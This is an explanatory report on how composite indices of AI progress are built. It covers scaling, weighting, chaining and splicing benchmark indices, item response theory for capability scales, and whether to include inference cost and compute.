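# Composite indicators of AI progress: how they are built and whether to include inference cost and compute

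## What a composite indicator of AI progress measures

A composite indicator, or composite index, combines several separate measures into one number by a stated rule. The consumer price index, for example, combines the prices of many goods, weighted by what households spend on each, into a single monthly figure. Researchers have built composites for artificial intelligence from patents, investment, broadband quality, test scores and many other measures. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* reviews nine such projects, seven of which produce one overall score per country. A composite that tracks the technology itself over time is harder to build, because the obvious measures of AI progress often diverge.

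Measures of AI prices and capability moved in different directions in 2026. The rental price of Nvidia's H100 AI chip rose 40%, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, an article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. The lowest price for a fixed level of performance kept falling, by a factor of 13 a year, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the posted prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many tests into one scale, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

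All of these figures can be right, because they measure different things. Anyone who wants to average them has to decide what the average is for, and then whether to include fast-changing components such as chip rents and the cost of running models. Leaving them out might remove noise or part of the trend. Economists have had the same argument about leaving food and energy prices out of "core" inflation.

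### The vocabulary

A model is the program produced by training, a long computation that adjusts the program's internal numbers to fit a large body of data. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Epoch AI notes that a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, while the cost of inference recurs with every use. Models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word, and sellers usually charge per million tokens. Compute is the computing work or capacity used for training and inference, as distinct from its price. Most of it comes from chips called GPUs. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so models released a year apart can be scored on the same tasks.

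The index words come from economics. Each measure that enters a composite is a component, and the components together with their weights form the basket. A weight is the share of the total that the builder gives to a component. The base period is the date at which the index equals 100. A common way to put these together, for components $x_1, \dots, x_K$ with weights $w_k$ that add up to one, is

$$I_t = 100 \cdot \exp\left(\sum_k w_k \,(\log x_{k,t} - \log x_{k,0})\right),$$

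where period 0 is the base period. In words: take each component's growth since the base period, average the growth rates using the weights, and scale the result so that it starts at 100.

An index can weight its indicators unequally even if it uses equal weights at every stage of averaging. The Government AI Readiness Index, one of those in Puerta Pereira's review, averages its indicators into ten dimensions, the dimensions into three pillars and the pillars into a score, with equal weights at each step. But one dimension has a single indicator (whether the country has a national AI strategy) and another has five, including broadband quality. Multiplying the weights through gives the strategy 1/12 of the final score and broadband quality 1/45, nearly a fourfold difference.

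Trend is the persistent part of an index's growth, and volatility is the size of its short-run movements around that trend. A component is volatile when its short-run movements are large compared with those of the rest of the basket. A headline index contains every component, while a core index leaves out or damps the volatile ones. Nobody observes the trend directly. For example, Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute had historically dropped around 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months in early 2026. Todd could not tell from the data available then whether this was a blip or the start of an upward trend.

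The jumps in a volatile series can also be part of its trend. Zhu estimated how fast AI prices fell after adjusting for model quality. Half of the decline over eighteen months came in February and September 2025, when the dataset first included prices for cheap and capable new models. A filter that treated those two months as outliers would have removed half of the decline.

### Signs and logarithms

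In this report, an index of progress rises when AI becomes more capable or cheaper, so prices enter it with a minus sign.

Growth rates are in natural logarithms, with the equivalent percentage beside them, because large percentage changes can't simply be added. A price that rises 40% and then falls 40% ends up 16% below where it started. In logs, the rise is $\ln 1.4 = 0.34$ and the fall that exactly undoes it is $-0.34$, so changes add up across months and components. A log change of $g$ is a percentage change of $e^g - 1$. Zhu's quality-adjusted price fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%. A thirteenfold fall is 2.56 in logs, or 92%. For small changes the two scales nearly coincide, so a log change of $-0.07$ is a fall of about 7%.

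The sign convention is harder to apply to chip rents. A higher rent hurts firms that buy AI services because it raises the cost of whatever runs on the chip. Todd sees a higher rent as possible evidence of faster progress, arguing that the price of compute should converge towards the value of the work AI can do with it. An H100 that costs around $2 an hour can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5 (an OpenAI model from 2025), so rents have plenty of room to rise as AI gets more useful. Both readings are reasonable, but a component can have only one sign in an index, and under the convention here a rising rent lowers the index.

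Epoch AI calls an ECI value "an abstract number", and the scale's zero point is a convention. GPT-5 scores 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which led the index in September 2026, scores 166. The zero point is arbitrary, so the 16-point gap can't be read as 11% growth, and some conversion is needed before a formula can combine points with prices.

### Four things that progress can mean

People who ask how fast AI is progressing may want to know any of the following, and each needs its own basket.

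| Question | What stays fixed | Components that fit | Components that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the best model do? | The tests, or a scale that links them | Benchmark scores of the strongest models | Prices, chip counts |
| What can a fixed budget buy? | The buyer's spending | Scores and prices of all models on sale | Records set by models outside the budget |
| What does a fixed capability cost? | A level of performance | Prices, and the tokens each model needs per task | Gains above the chosen level |
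| How much is going in? | The unit of compute or money | Chip sales, training compute, spending | Benchmark scores |

Someone worried about dangerous abilities mostly cares about what the best model can do, whatever it costs. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, takes this approach in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. It describes nine scales of human ability, such as language, creativity and social interaction, and places the state of the art on one of five levels in each, without considering prices or compute.

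The budget question and the cost question look like the same question, and they do use the same data, but the answers come in different units and can differ enormously in size. Let $c(p, t)$ be the highest capability that a price $p$ buys at time $t$. The budget question holds $p$ still and follows $c$. The cost question holds $c$ still and follows $p$, which gives

$$\left.\frac{d \log p}{dt}\right|_{c} = -\,\frac{\partial c / \partial t}{\partial c / \partial \log p}.$$

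The yearly fall in the cost of a fixed capability, counted in factors of ten, equals the yearly capability gain at a given price divided by the extra capability that ten times the price buys. Suppose capability at every price rises by 10 points a year. If paying ten times as much buys 10 extra points, last year's performance now costs a tenth of what it did. If it buys only 5 extra points, last year's performance costs a hundredth. The price statistic differs by a factor of ten even though the yearly gain is the same. This is plausibly part of why Epoch AI, in an earlier analysis of six benchmarks, found prices falling by a factor of anywhere from 9 to 900 a year, depending on the performance milestone it held fixed.

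Over eighteen months in 2025 and 2026, the average list price of the models on sale in Zhu's data rose by about 7% a year (0.07 in logs), while their average capability rose by about one and a half standard deviations. A buyer who kept paying roughly the average price got a much better model, but an index of average prices would have shown no progress.

Some popular measures fit none of the four questions. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) describes data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, on what American businesses pay per million tokens. That figure fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September, a drop of 41% (0.53 in logs). Ramp's chief economist attributed the drop to a mix of price cuts by AI companies and customers moving to cheaper, simpler models. The price cuts count as progress under the cost question. The switching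 is a change in what customers buy, and it would have lowered the average even if no seller had changed a price. Anyone building a progress index would need to separate these two effects before including the figure.

### Components that reflect one ability and components that make up a total

Whether an index can do without a component depends on how that component relates to the target. Take ten mathematics benchmarks. Each is an imperfect reading of one underlying ability, and the ability would still be there if nobody had written any particular test. With $\theta$ for the ability and $x_k$ for the score on test $k$,

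$$x_k = \lambda_k \theta + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the score responds to the ability and $\varepsilon_k$ is error. Measurement specialists call components like these reflective. Any one of them is dispensable. If the errors are independent, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, an average over ten equally responsive tests has a standard error of $0.32\sigma$ and an average over nine has $0.33\sigma$. Dropping a test costs a little precision and leaves the target alone.

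Constitutive components (often called "formative" in the literature) make up the thing being measured. The cost of living, for example, consists of costs such as rent, food and fuel, and is not a separate quantity that they reflect. If a household spends 50% on housing, 30% on food and 20% on energy, and the log prices rise by 0.04, 0.03 and 0.20 in a year, the index rises by 0.069, or 7.1%. If energy is dropped and the other weights are rescaled to sum to one, the index rises by 0.036, or 3.7%. Dropping energy removes no measurement error, and it leaves out a bill the household still paid. The lower figure may well be a better forecast of next year's inflation if energy prices fall back, but it understates how much the household's cost of living rose.

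Capability indices are reflective by design. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the ECI estimates one capability number per model, using a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different papers. This method makes a long series possible even though old benchmarks must be replaced with new ones. Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate (the best models get close to full marks) within one to three years.

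Reflective components are less interchangeable in practice than the equation suggests. Zhu built a similar scale from ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, found that six of them might have leaked into models' training data, and rebuilt the scale without those six. The ranking of models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998), but the distances between models changed enough to cut one estimate of the yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices from 59% to 32% (0.89 to 0.38 in logs). Dropping tests therefore matters much more for estimating a growth rate than for identifying which model is ahead.

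There is also probably more than one ability. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall ECI, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If mathematics and software engineering are partly separate abilities, then removing the mathematics tests changes the definition of capability, much as removing fuel prices changes the definition of the cost of living.

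An index that combines capability, inference cost and compute is closer to the constitutive case, in which the components define what the index measures. If all three reflected a single quantity called "AI progress", they should rise and fall together once their signs are aligned, but in 2026 chip rents and the price of fixed performance moved in opposite directions. Dropping inference cost because it is volatile therefore changes what the index measures. To justify dropping it, the builder needs a further reason to think that the movements will reverse or that the question the index addresses never concerned cost.

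### Inputs, efficiency and outputs

Inputs are the money, chips, compute and researchers' time that developers put into AI. Outputs are what the resulting models can do. Efficiency is output per unit of input, and it improves when, for example, a better training method reaches the same test score with less compute.

Epoch AI estimates that one input, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (0.92 in logs). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that another, Anthropic's spending on compute, is growing fourfold a year (1.39). Whether a gain counts as input or efficiency depends on how compute is measured. Over one recent year, Epoch AI found that world computing capacity grew 2.6-fold when counted in simple arithmetic operations, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, grew 4.6-fold.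 The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from better hardware design, which counts as efficiency if compute is measured in operations and as input if it is measured in agents served.

Putting an input and its output into the same index can count the same progress twice. Let $x$ be the log growth of compute, $e$ the log growth of efficiency, and $y$ the log growth of capability on some suitable scale, with

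$$y = \beta x + e,$$

where $\beta$ is how strongly capability responds to compute. A builder who gives capability the weight $w_y$ and compute the weight $w_x$ gets

$$w_y\, y + w_x\, x = (w_y \beta + w_x)\, x + w_y\, e.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and two weights of one half, compute has an effective weight of 1 and efficiency a weight of one half. If compute growth slows by 0.4, the index slows by 0.4, rather than the 0.2 you would expect from the published weight on compute. Progress that came entirely from better methods would raise the index half as much as the same progress from more chips. Anyone building an index would probably not choose this weighting on purpose.

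The same thing happens less visibly with prices. Zhu splits the quality-adjusted price change of $-0.51$ a year into the change in average list prices ($+0.07$) and the effect of rising capability ($-0.58$), so the whole decline comes from better models. Averaging this price index with a capability index counts the same gains twice, once as higher scores and again as a lower price for a given score. Chip rents overlap with inference prices in a similar way, because rent is one of an inference seller's costs. The size of this overlap depends on pass-through, the share of a cost change that shows up in the price of the product.

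There are still reasons to include inputs. Compute that a developer buys this year goes into models that come out later, so an input series may carry early information that benchmark scores lack. Good tests also do not exist for every ability, and the OECD uses expert judgement to fill the gaps for creativity and social interaction. Todd presents benchmarks, company revenue, researcher productivity and compute prices side by side without adding them up, which keeps the information from inputs and avoids double counting. A builder who wants a single number has to choose the effective weights first and derive the published weights from them. With $\beta = 1$, capability already weights compute and efficiency equally, so adding compute makes sense only if the builder wants it to count for more than efficiency, for example because the index is meant to forecast.

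## Scaling, weighting and combining the components

The builder of a composite indicator must put its components on a common scale, then choose weights and a rule for averaging them. Without a common scale, a chip's rental price in dollars per hour, a benchmark score in per cent and a price per million tokens have no meaningful average. The standard guide to these steps is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It covers composites that rank countries, so some of its methods need adapting for an index that follows one technology over time. Choices about scaling, weighting and averaging can matter more than the data. An index of two equally weighted components can show 5.55-fold or 1.98-fold growth, depending only on which year the builder sets to 100.

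### Putting components on a common scale

Min-max scaling sets the lowest value in a reference group to 0 and the highest to 1. A z-score counts how many standard deviations a value lies from the group's mean. For component $k$ at time $t$,

$$\text{min-max} = \frac{x_{k,t} - \min_k}{\max_k - \min_k}, \qquad \text{z-score} = \frac{x_{k,t} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

An index over time depends heavily on when the builder measures the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum used for scaling. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 on a benchmark, and the next year's three score 60, 70 and 80. The OECD's formula recomputes z-scores each year, which gives -1.2, 0 and 1.2 in both years, so the index shows no progress. If the builder keeps the first year's mean and standard deviation, the second year's models get 1.2, 2.4 and 3.7.

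Fixed min-max ends avoid this problem, but they act as hidden weights. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages nine benchmarks. One of them, AA-Briefcase, produces Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. The company converts each rating to $(\text{Elo} - 500)/2000$ and limits the result to between 0 and 1, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The best rating in October 2026 was 1,812, which converts to 0.656. With a 15% weight, that adds 9.8 points to an index with a maximum of 100. If the company had set the upper end at 2,000 instead of 2,500, the same rating would add 13.1 points, with no change to the published weight.

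Prices are better measured in logs. A fall from $10 to $1 and a fall from $1 to $0.10 are both 90% declines, and each lowers the natural log of the price by 2.30. On a min-max scale from $0 to $10, the first fall covers 90% of the range and the second 9%, so a steady decline would appear to have nearly stopped.

Taking logs of benchmark scores works badly, because a rise from 2% to 4% would then count as much as a rise from 40% to 80%. Scales on which equal steps mean roughly equal gains, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, can enter an index in points alongside log prices. The builder then has to decide how many points are worth a halving of the price. They can set that number by judgement or use hedonic regression to estimate it from what buyers pay for better models (see "Building a price index that allows for better models").

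Some composites use cruder scales. According to Puerta Pereira's review, the AI and Democratic Values Index scores each of twelve questions 1, 0.5 or 0 and adds up the scores. The OECD objects to such categories because they discard most of the variation and make it hard to track increases over time.

### Weights as exchange rates

Most composites give every component the same weight. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements" and warns that equal weights can hide a lack of evidence for any particular choice. It adds that in an arithmetic or geometric average, weights are trade-offs between components, not measures of importance. In the Intelligence Index, the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 has a weight of 15%, and GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, has 5%. A gain of 10 percentage points on FrontierCode therefore offsets a loss of 30 on GDP.pdf. A builder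 who finds that trade-off unreasonable should change the weights, whatever they think about the relative importance of coding.

Weights can also be based on usage data. Artificial Analysis publishes six further indexes for particular fields and, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, weights each ability by how often it appears in real tasks in that field. AutomationBench-AA, which tests workflows across business software, gets 35% of the weight in the strategy and operations index and 5% in the legal one.

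### The formulas economists use

Price statisticians usually take their weights from spending. Let $r_k$ be the price of item $k$ now divided by its price in the first period, let $s_{k,0}$ and $s_{k,1}$ be its shares of spending in the first period and now, and let $K$ be the number of items. The main formulas are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Laspeyres: } & P_L = \sum_k s_{k,0}\, r_k \\
\text{Paasche: } & P_P = \Big(\sum_k s_{k,1}\, r_k^{-1}\Big)^{-1} \\
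\text{Fisher: } & P_F = \sqrt{P_L P_P} \\
\text{Törnqvist: } & P_T = \prod_k r_k^{(s_{k,0}+s_{k,1})/2} \\
\text{Jevons: } & P_J = \prod_k r_k^{1/K}
\end{aligned}$$

The Laspeyres index is the cost of the old basket at new prices, divided by its cost at old prices. The Paasche index does the same for the new basket.

Suppose a firm spends $100 on a strong model at $10 per million tokens and $100 on a small model at $1. A year later, the small model's price has fallen to $0.10 and the firm spends $300 on it. Nothing about the strong model has changed, including how much the firm spends on it, but the small model's share of spending has risen from 50% to 75%.

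| Index | What it assumes about weights | Price level after a year | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Buyers keep the quantities of the first period | 0.55 | 45% |
| Paasche | Buyers always bought today's quantities | 0.13 | 87% |
| Fisher | Both baskets deserve equal say | 0.27 | 73% |
| Törnqvist | The average of the old and new spending shares is representative | 0.24 | 76% |
| Jevons | Every item takes an equal share of spending in both periods | 0.32 | 68% |

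When prices move by a few per cent a year, these formulas mostly agree. Here one price fell 90% and the buyer used 30 times as many of the cheaper tokens, so the measured fall ranges from 0.60 to 2.05 in logs, depending on the formula. The Laspeyres index doesn't reflect the switch to the cheap model. The Paasche index values all the extra tokens at the old price, though the firm plainly didn't want that many at that price. Fisher and Törnqvist usually give similar results, and a builder with spending data should probably use one of them for the price part of an AI index.

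No such data exist for weighing capability against price, because nobody buys the two separately. An index that combines them has to use stated weights, in either an arithmetic or a geometric average. The formula in the previous section is a Jevons index with stated weights in place of $1/K$.

### Why the base year changes the answer

Suppose capability rises from 100 to 110 on a scale where ratios make sense, while affordability (the inverse of price) rises from 100 to 1,000. With equal weights and the first year as the base, the arithmetic index rises from 100 to $(110 + 1000)/2 = 555$.

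If the last year is the base, both components end at 100. Capability starts at 90.9 and affordability at 10, so the index starts at their average, 50.5, and grows by a factor of $100/50.5 = 1.98$. Its log growth is 0.68, compared with 1.71 when the first year is the base.

Both calculations are correct. Setting each component to 100 in a base year fixes its unit, so equal weights give the components equal shares of the index only in that year. With the first year as the base, affordability makes up half the index at the start and 90% at the end. With the last year as the base, it makes up 10% at the start and half at the end. A component's growth over the period is weighted by its share at the start, so affordability's growth gets a weight of one half on the first-year base and about one tenth on the last-year base.

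The geometric mean does not have this problem. It grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.1 \times 10} = 3.32$ on either base, because changing the base multiplies each component by a constant, and the constants cancel when you divide one year by another. With two equally weighted components, the Fisher index gives exactly the same result, since $\sqrt{5.55 \times 1.98} = 3.32$.

The arithmetic index gets worse if the same growth continues.

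| Year | Capability | Affordability | Arithmetic index | Affordability's share of it | Geometric index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 1,000 | 555 | 90% | 332 |
| 2 | 121 | 10,000 | 5,061 | 98.8% | 1,100 |
| 3 | 133 | 100,000 | 50,067 | 99.9% | 3,648 |

By year 3 the arithmetic index measures almost only price. If capability had doubled that year instead of rising 10%, the arithmetic index would have been 0.1% higher and the geometric index 35% higher.

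The geometric mean doesn't make the components contribute equally, though. Affordability supplies 1.15 of the index's yearly log growth of 1.20, or 96%, because it grows so much faster. Without affordability, the index would grow by a factor of 1.10 a year instead of 3.32. Switching to a geometric mean therefore doesn't settle whether to include inference cost, and that decision still determines most of the trend.

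### Compensation and real influence

In any average, a gain in one component can make up for a loss in another. Geometric averaging allows less of this than arithmetic averaging when one score is very low. For example, a model that scores 90 and 10 on two tests has the same arithmetic mean as a model that scores 50 on both, but its geometric mean is 30 rather than 50. Geometric averaging still allows a lot of compensation. In an equal-weight geometric index of capability and affordability, a 10% price cut exactly cancels a 10% loss of capability, even though the lower price doesn't help someone whose task the weaker model can't do.

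Artificial Analysis doesn't let strong results offset certain failures within some of its benchmarks, but it does let scores on different benchmarks offset each other. An attempt at a FrontierCode task scores zero if it fails any blocking check, and an AutomationBench-AA task scores zero if the model breaks any guardrail. But the index gives a 10% weight to the accuracy of a model's answers to factual questions and a 5% weight to avoiding made-up answers, so a one-point gain in accuracy offsets a two-point increase in hallucination.

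Stated weights also say little about which components actually move an index. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, proposed measuring influence with Karl Pearson's correlation ratio, which they call the main effect:

$$S_k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[I \mid x_k]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(I)}.$$

A component's influence on an index $I$ can be measured by $S_k$, the share of the variation in $I$ that is predictable from component $k$ alone. If the components are independent and the index is a weighted sum, $S_k$ is proportional to $w_k^2\sigma_k^2$, where $w_k$ is the component's weight and $\sigma_k$ is its standard deviation. For example, if yearly log growth has a standard deviation of 0.1 for capability and 0.5 for price, then with equal weights price accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the variation in the index's growth. The two components would have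 equal influence if capability had a weight of 5/6 and price a weight of 1/6.

Reweighting like this reduces the influence of a volatile component without dropping it. The OECD notes the same effect in business-cycle indexes, where scaling each series by its typical deviation gives less weight to the irregular ones. However, this method accounts for how much a component's growth varies but not how fast it grows on average. A price that fell by the same factor every year would have no variation in its growth and so a main effect of zero, yet it could account for nearly all of the index's trend. A builder should therefore report each component's contribution to average growth, $w_k g_k$ (where $g_k$ is its mean log growth), next to its main effect.

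Correlation between indicators makes it harder to give each one its intended influence. In an OECD example, an index of e-business readiness, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. Suppose the builder wants internet use to have twice the influence of websites. If the two have equal spread and a linear relationship, websites have $0.88^2 = 77\%$ of the main effect of internet use even with a weight of zero, because the two rise and fall together. No set of positive weights can lower the ratio to one half. Paruolo and colleagues examined five composites, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and often found this kind of obstacle. In many cases, an indicator's declared importance was very different from its main effect.

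The Intelligence Index has a similar gap. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 46. The two models' scores on three science and expert-knowledge benchmarks differ by 31, 25 and 16 percentage points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Multiplied by the benchmarks' stated weights, which total 35%, these differences account for about 8.5 points, or about 70% of the 12-point lead.

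### Chaining, drift and splicing

A direct index compares every period with the base. A chained index compares each period with the one before and multiplies the links:

$$I_{0,T} = P_{0,1} \times P_{1,2} \times \cdots \times P_{T-1,T}.$$

Each link in a chained index uses only items that exist in both of two neighbouring periods, so new models can enter, old ones can leave, and the weights can change. This is useful for AI, where few of the models in a basket will still matter two years later.

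Chaining can cause chain drift, where the index fails to return to its starting point after its components have done so. Suppose affordability doubles one month and halves the next, while capability stays still. An equal-weight arithmetic chain gives $1.5 \times 0.75 = 1.125$, a 12.5% rise even though both components are back where they started. In general, when a component with weight $w$ moves by $s$ in logs and then back, this chain gains $w(1-w)(e^s + e^{-s} - 2)$. If the 40% rise in H100 chip rents in 2026 reversed, it would add 2.9% to an index that gave rents half the weight. The bias is always upward and grows roughly with the square of the movement, so volatile components cause most of it.

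A chained geometric index can drift when its weights change, even if it uses the Törnqvist formula. Suppose a seller halves an item's price for one month and buyers bring their large jobs forward, raising the item's share of spending from 50% to 80%. The next month the price returns to normal and the share drops to 20%, because buyers have already done the work. A month later the share is back at 50%. The chained Törnqvist index ends 10% below where it began, although every price and share is the same as at the start. An index with stated weights can avoid this drift simply by keeping its weights fixed between announced revisions.

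Overlap splicing applies the chaining idea to a revision of the index itself. The publisher computes the old and new versions for the same period $s$ and then extends the old series with the growth of the new one:

$$I_t = I_s \times \frac{V^{\text{new}}_t}{V^{\text{new}}_s} \quad \text{for } t \ge s.$$

Here $V^{\text{new}}$ is the score under the new version. The level of the new version drops out and only its growth matters.

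### An index that keeps replacing its benchmarks

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, released on 27 October 2026, is the arithmetic average of four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight | Best result at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Complete tasks from multi-week business projects | 15% | 1,812 Elo |
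| | AutomationBench-AA | Run workflows across business software | 5% | 78% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Write code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 15% | 46% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks on a command line | 15% | 63% |
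| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve 40 research-level physics questions | 10% | 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions without making things up | 15% | 48 (own scale) |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 hard expert questions | 10% | 68% |

Ten months earlier, in January, version 4.0 had ten benchmarks, also in four equal categories. Artificial Analysis has since dropped six of them, some after first upgrading them, and moved the other four to revised or harder editions.

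Artificial Analysis reports cost alongside the index, not as part of it. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting, where it does little reasoning before it answers, and 58 at its highest, but the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at $1.27 per task. An index of top scores tracks the best performance a buyer can get regardless of price, so some of its growth may come from developers offering more expensive settings.

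The published scores can't be used to track progress over time because the index changes between versions. The newsletter writer datamager noticed that the top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 by the summer of 2026, while OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. The top score fell even though the models had improved a great deal, because Artificial Analysis had replaced easy benchmarks with harder ones. When it launched version 4.0 in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

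An overlap splice repairs the break between versions 3.0 and 4.0 by using a model scored under both. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 73 points under version 3.0, as Aigazine reported, and led version 4.0 with 50, so the linking factor is $73/50 = 1.46$. The top score under version 4.0 had reached 61 by 31 May 2026, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). On the old scale, that is $61 \times 1.46 \approx 89$. The published series therefore falls 16%, from 73 to 61, while the spliced series rises 22% (0.20 in logs), from 73 to 89.

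The repaired number is still rough. The builder could just as well have added the 23-point difference instead of multiplying, which gives 84 and a rise of 15%, and neither method is clearly right for percentage scores. The result also depends on which models form the overlap. datamager found that one version change moved published scores by 30% on average and by up to 50% for the most affected model, and a splice through a model whose score halved would use a factor of 2. When version 5 replaced version 4.3, the gap between the leader and the best model that Artificial Analysis counts as open-weights (meaning that anyone can download it) grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis includes Kimi K3.1 Pro in that category, although Moonshot AI had not yet released it for download. The best model that people could already download was 26 points behind the leader. No single factor can reproduce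 a change in gaps like this, so a splice should at least use the average over many models and report the spread.

Joining August 2025 to October 2026 takes six of these links, because Artificial Analysis changed the benchmarks or their weights in versions 3.0, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 5.0. If each link had an independent error of 3%, the whole chain would have an error of about 7%. Each link also requires scores for the same models under both the old and new versions. Artificial Analysis no longer displays its old leaderboards, but datamager recovered them from the Internet Archive.

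Smaller revisions also matter when the top scores are close. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the models that grade some of its tests. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points, nearly the gap between first and third place when version 5 launched.

Deleting the months in which the version changed is a poor way to avoid splicing, because those months probably contain more progress than average. Revisions come when models have become too good for the existing tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep its index stable during major launches, but was introducing version 4.2 because the frontier had moved so quickly in recent weeks. It removed one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, because the best models had saturated it.

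Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index together with version 5 to track capability on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate from item response theory, the family of methods behind Epoch AI's index, which the next section explains. The Intelligence Index will presumably keep restarting. Its top score rose from 58 to 65 in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is a real gain within version 5, but comparing the 65 with the 69 of August 2025 would wrongly suggest that AI got worse.

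## Building a capability index from many benchmarks

Splicing an index adds error at each revision. The alternative is to estimate the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from all available scores, which puts old and new tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. By September 2026 the ECI drew on 59 benchmarks and covered 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

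### Why single benchmarks saturate

Two models that both score 0% on a benchmark, or both score 100%, may still differ greatly in ability. A benchmark can only tell models apart while they get some questions right and some wrong, and Epoch AI points out that models improve so quickly that they spend little time in that range.

The ECI describes this with an S-shaped curve. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

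$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model with $C_m = D_b$ should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. When the questions are about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steeper than for a mix of easy and hard questions.

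Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles).

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

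The last row follows from the formula. A score of 20% means $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b) = -\ln 4$ and a score of 80% means $+\ln 4$, so the corresponding values of $C_m$ are $2 \ln 4 / \alpha_b$, or $2.77/\alpha_b$, apart. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the best models cross ARC-AGI's useful range in about 11 months and WeirdML's in about two and a half years. That fits Epoch AI's observation that benchmarks saturate within one to three years. Before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), the best models gained only 6 points a year, and the same tests would have lasted more than twice as long.

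A nearly saturated benchmark still produces scores, but each one carries little information about capability. In Epoch AI's current model, each benchmark has a noise level $\sigma_b$, the standard deviation of scores around the curve when the expected score is 50%. The noise at other scores is $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. Dividing by the steepness of the curve, $\alpha_b\,\mu(1-\mu)$, gives the approximate error in capability that a single score leaves:

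$$\text{error in } C_m \approx \frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}.$$

With $\sigma_b = 0.1$, a score of 50% on ARC-AGI measures capability with a standard error of about 1.9 points. The standard error rises to 4.4 points at a score of 95% and to 9.6 points, or about eight months of progress at the frontier, at 99%.

The ECI's weights follow from the same formula. A good estimate weights each score by one over its squared error, so at equal noise a 50% score on ARC-AGI counts nearly seven times as much as a 50% score on WeirdML. A benchmark's weight also falls as models saturate it, which avoids the abrupt replacements that disrupt the Artificial Analysis index. However, the weights depend on statistical signal, not on how much the tested skill matters. The builder's judgement comes in through the choice of benchmarks, because ten mathematics tests pull the index towards mathematics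 more than one would.

### How shared models link old tests to new ones

Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the old test and model B scores 88%. The log odds of 88% are $\ln(0.88/0.12) = 2.0$, so B is 20 points more capable than A. On the new test B scores 12% and a later model, C, scores 50%, so C is 20 points above B and 40 above A. The formula then predicts that C would score 98% on the old test and A 2% on the new one.

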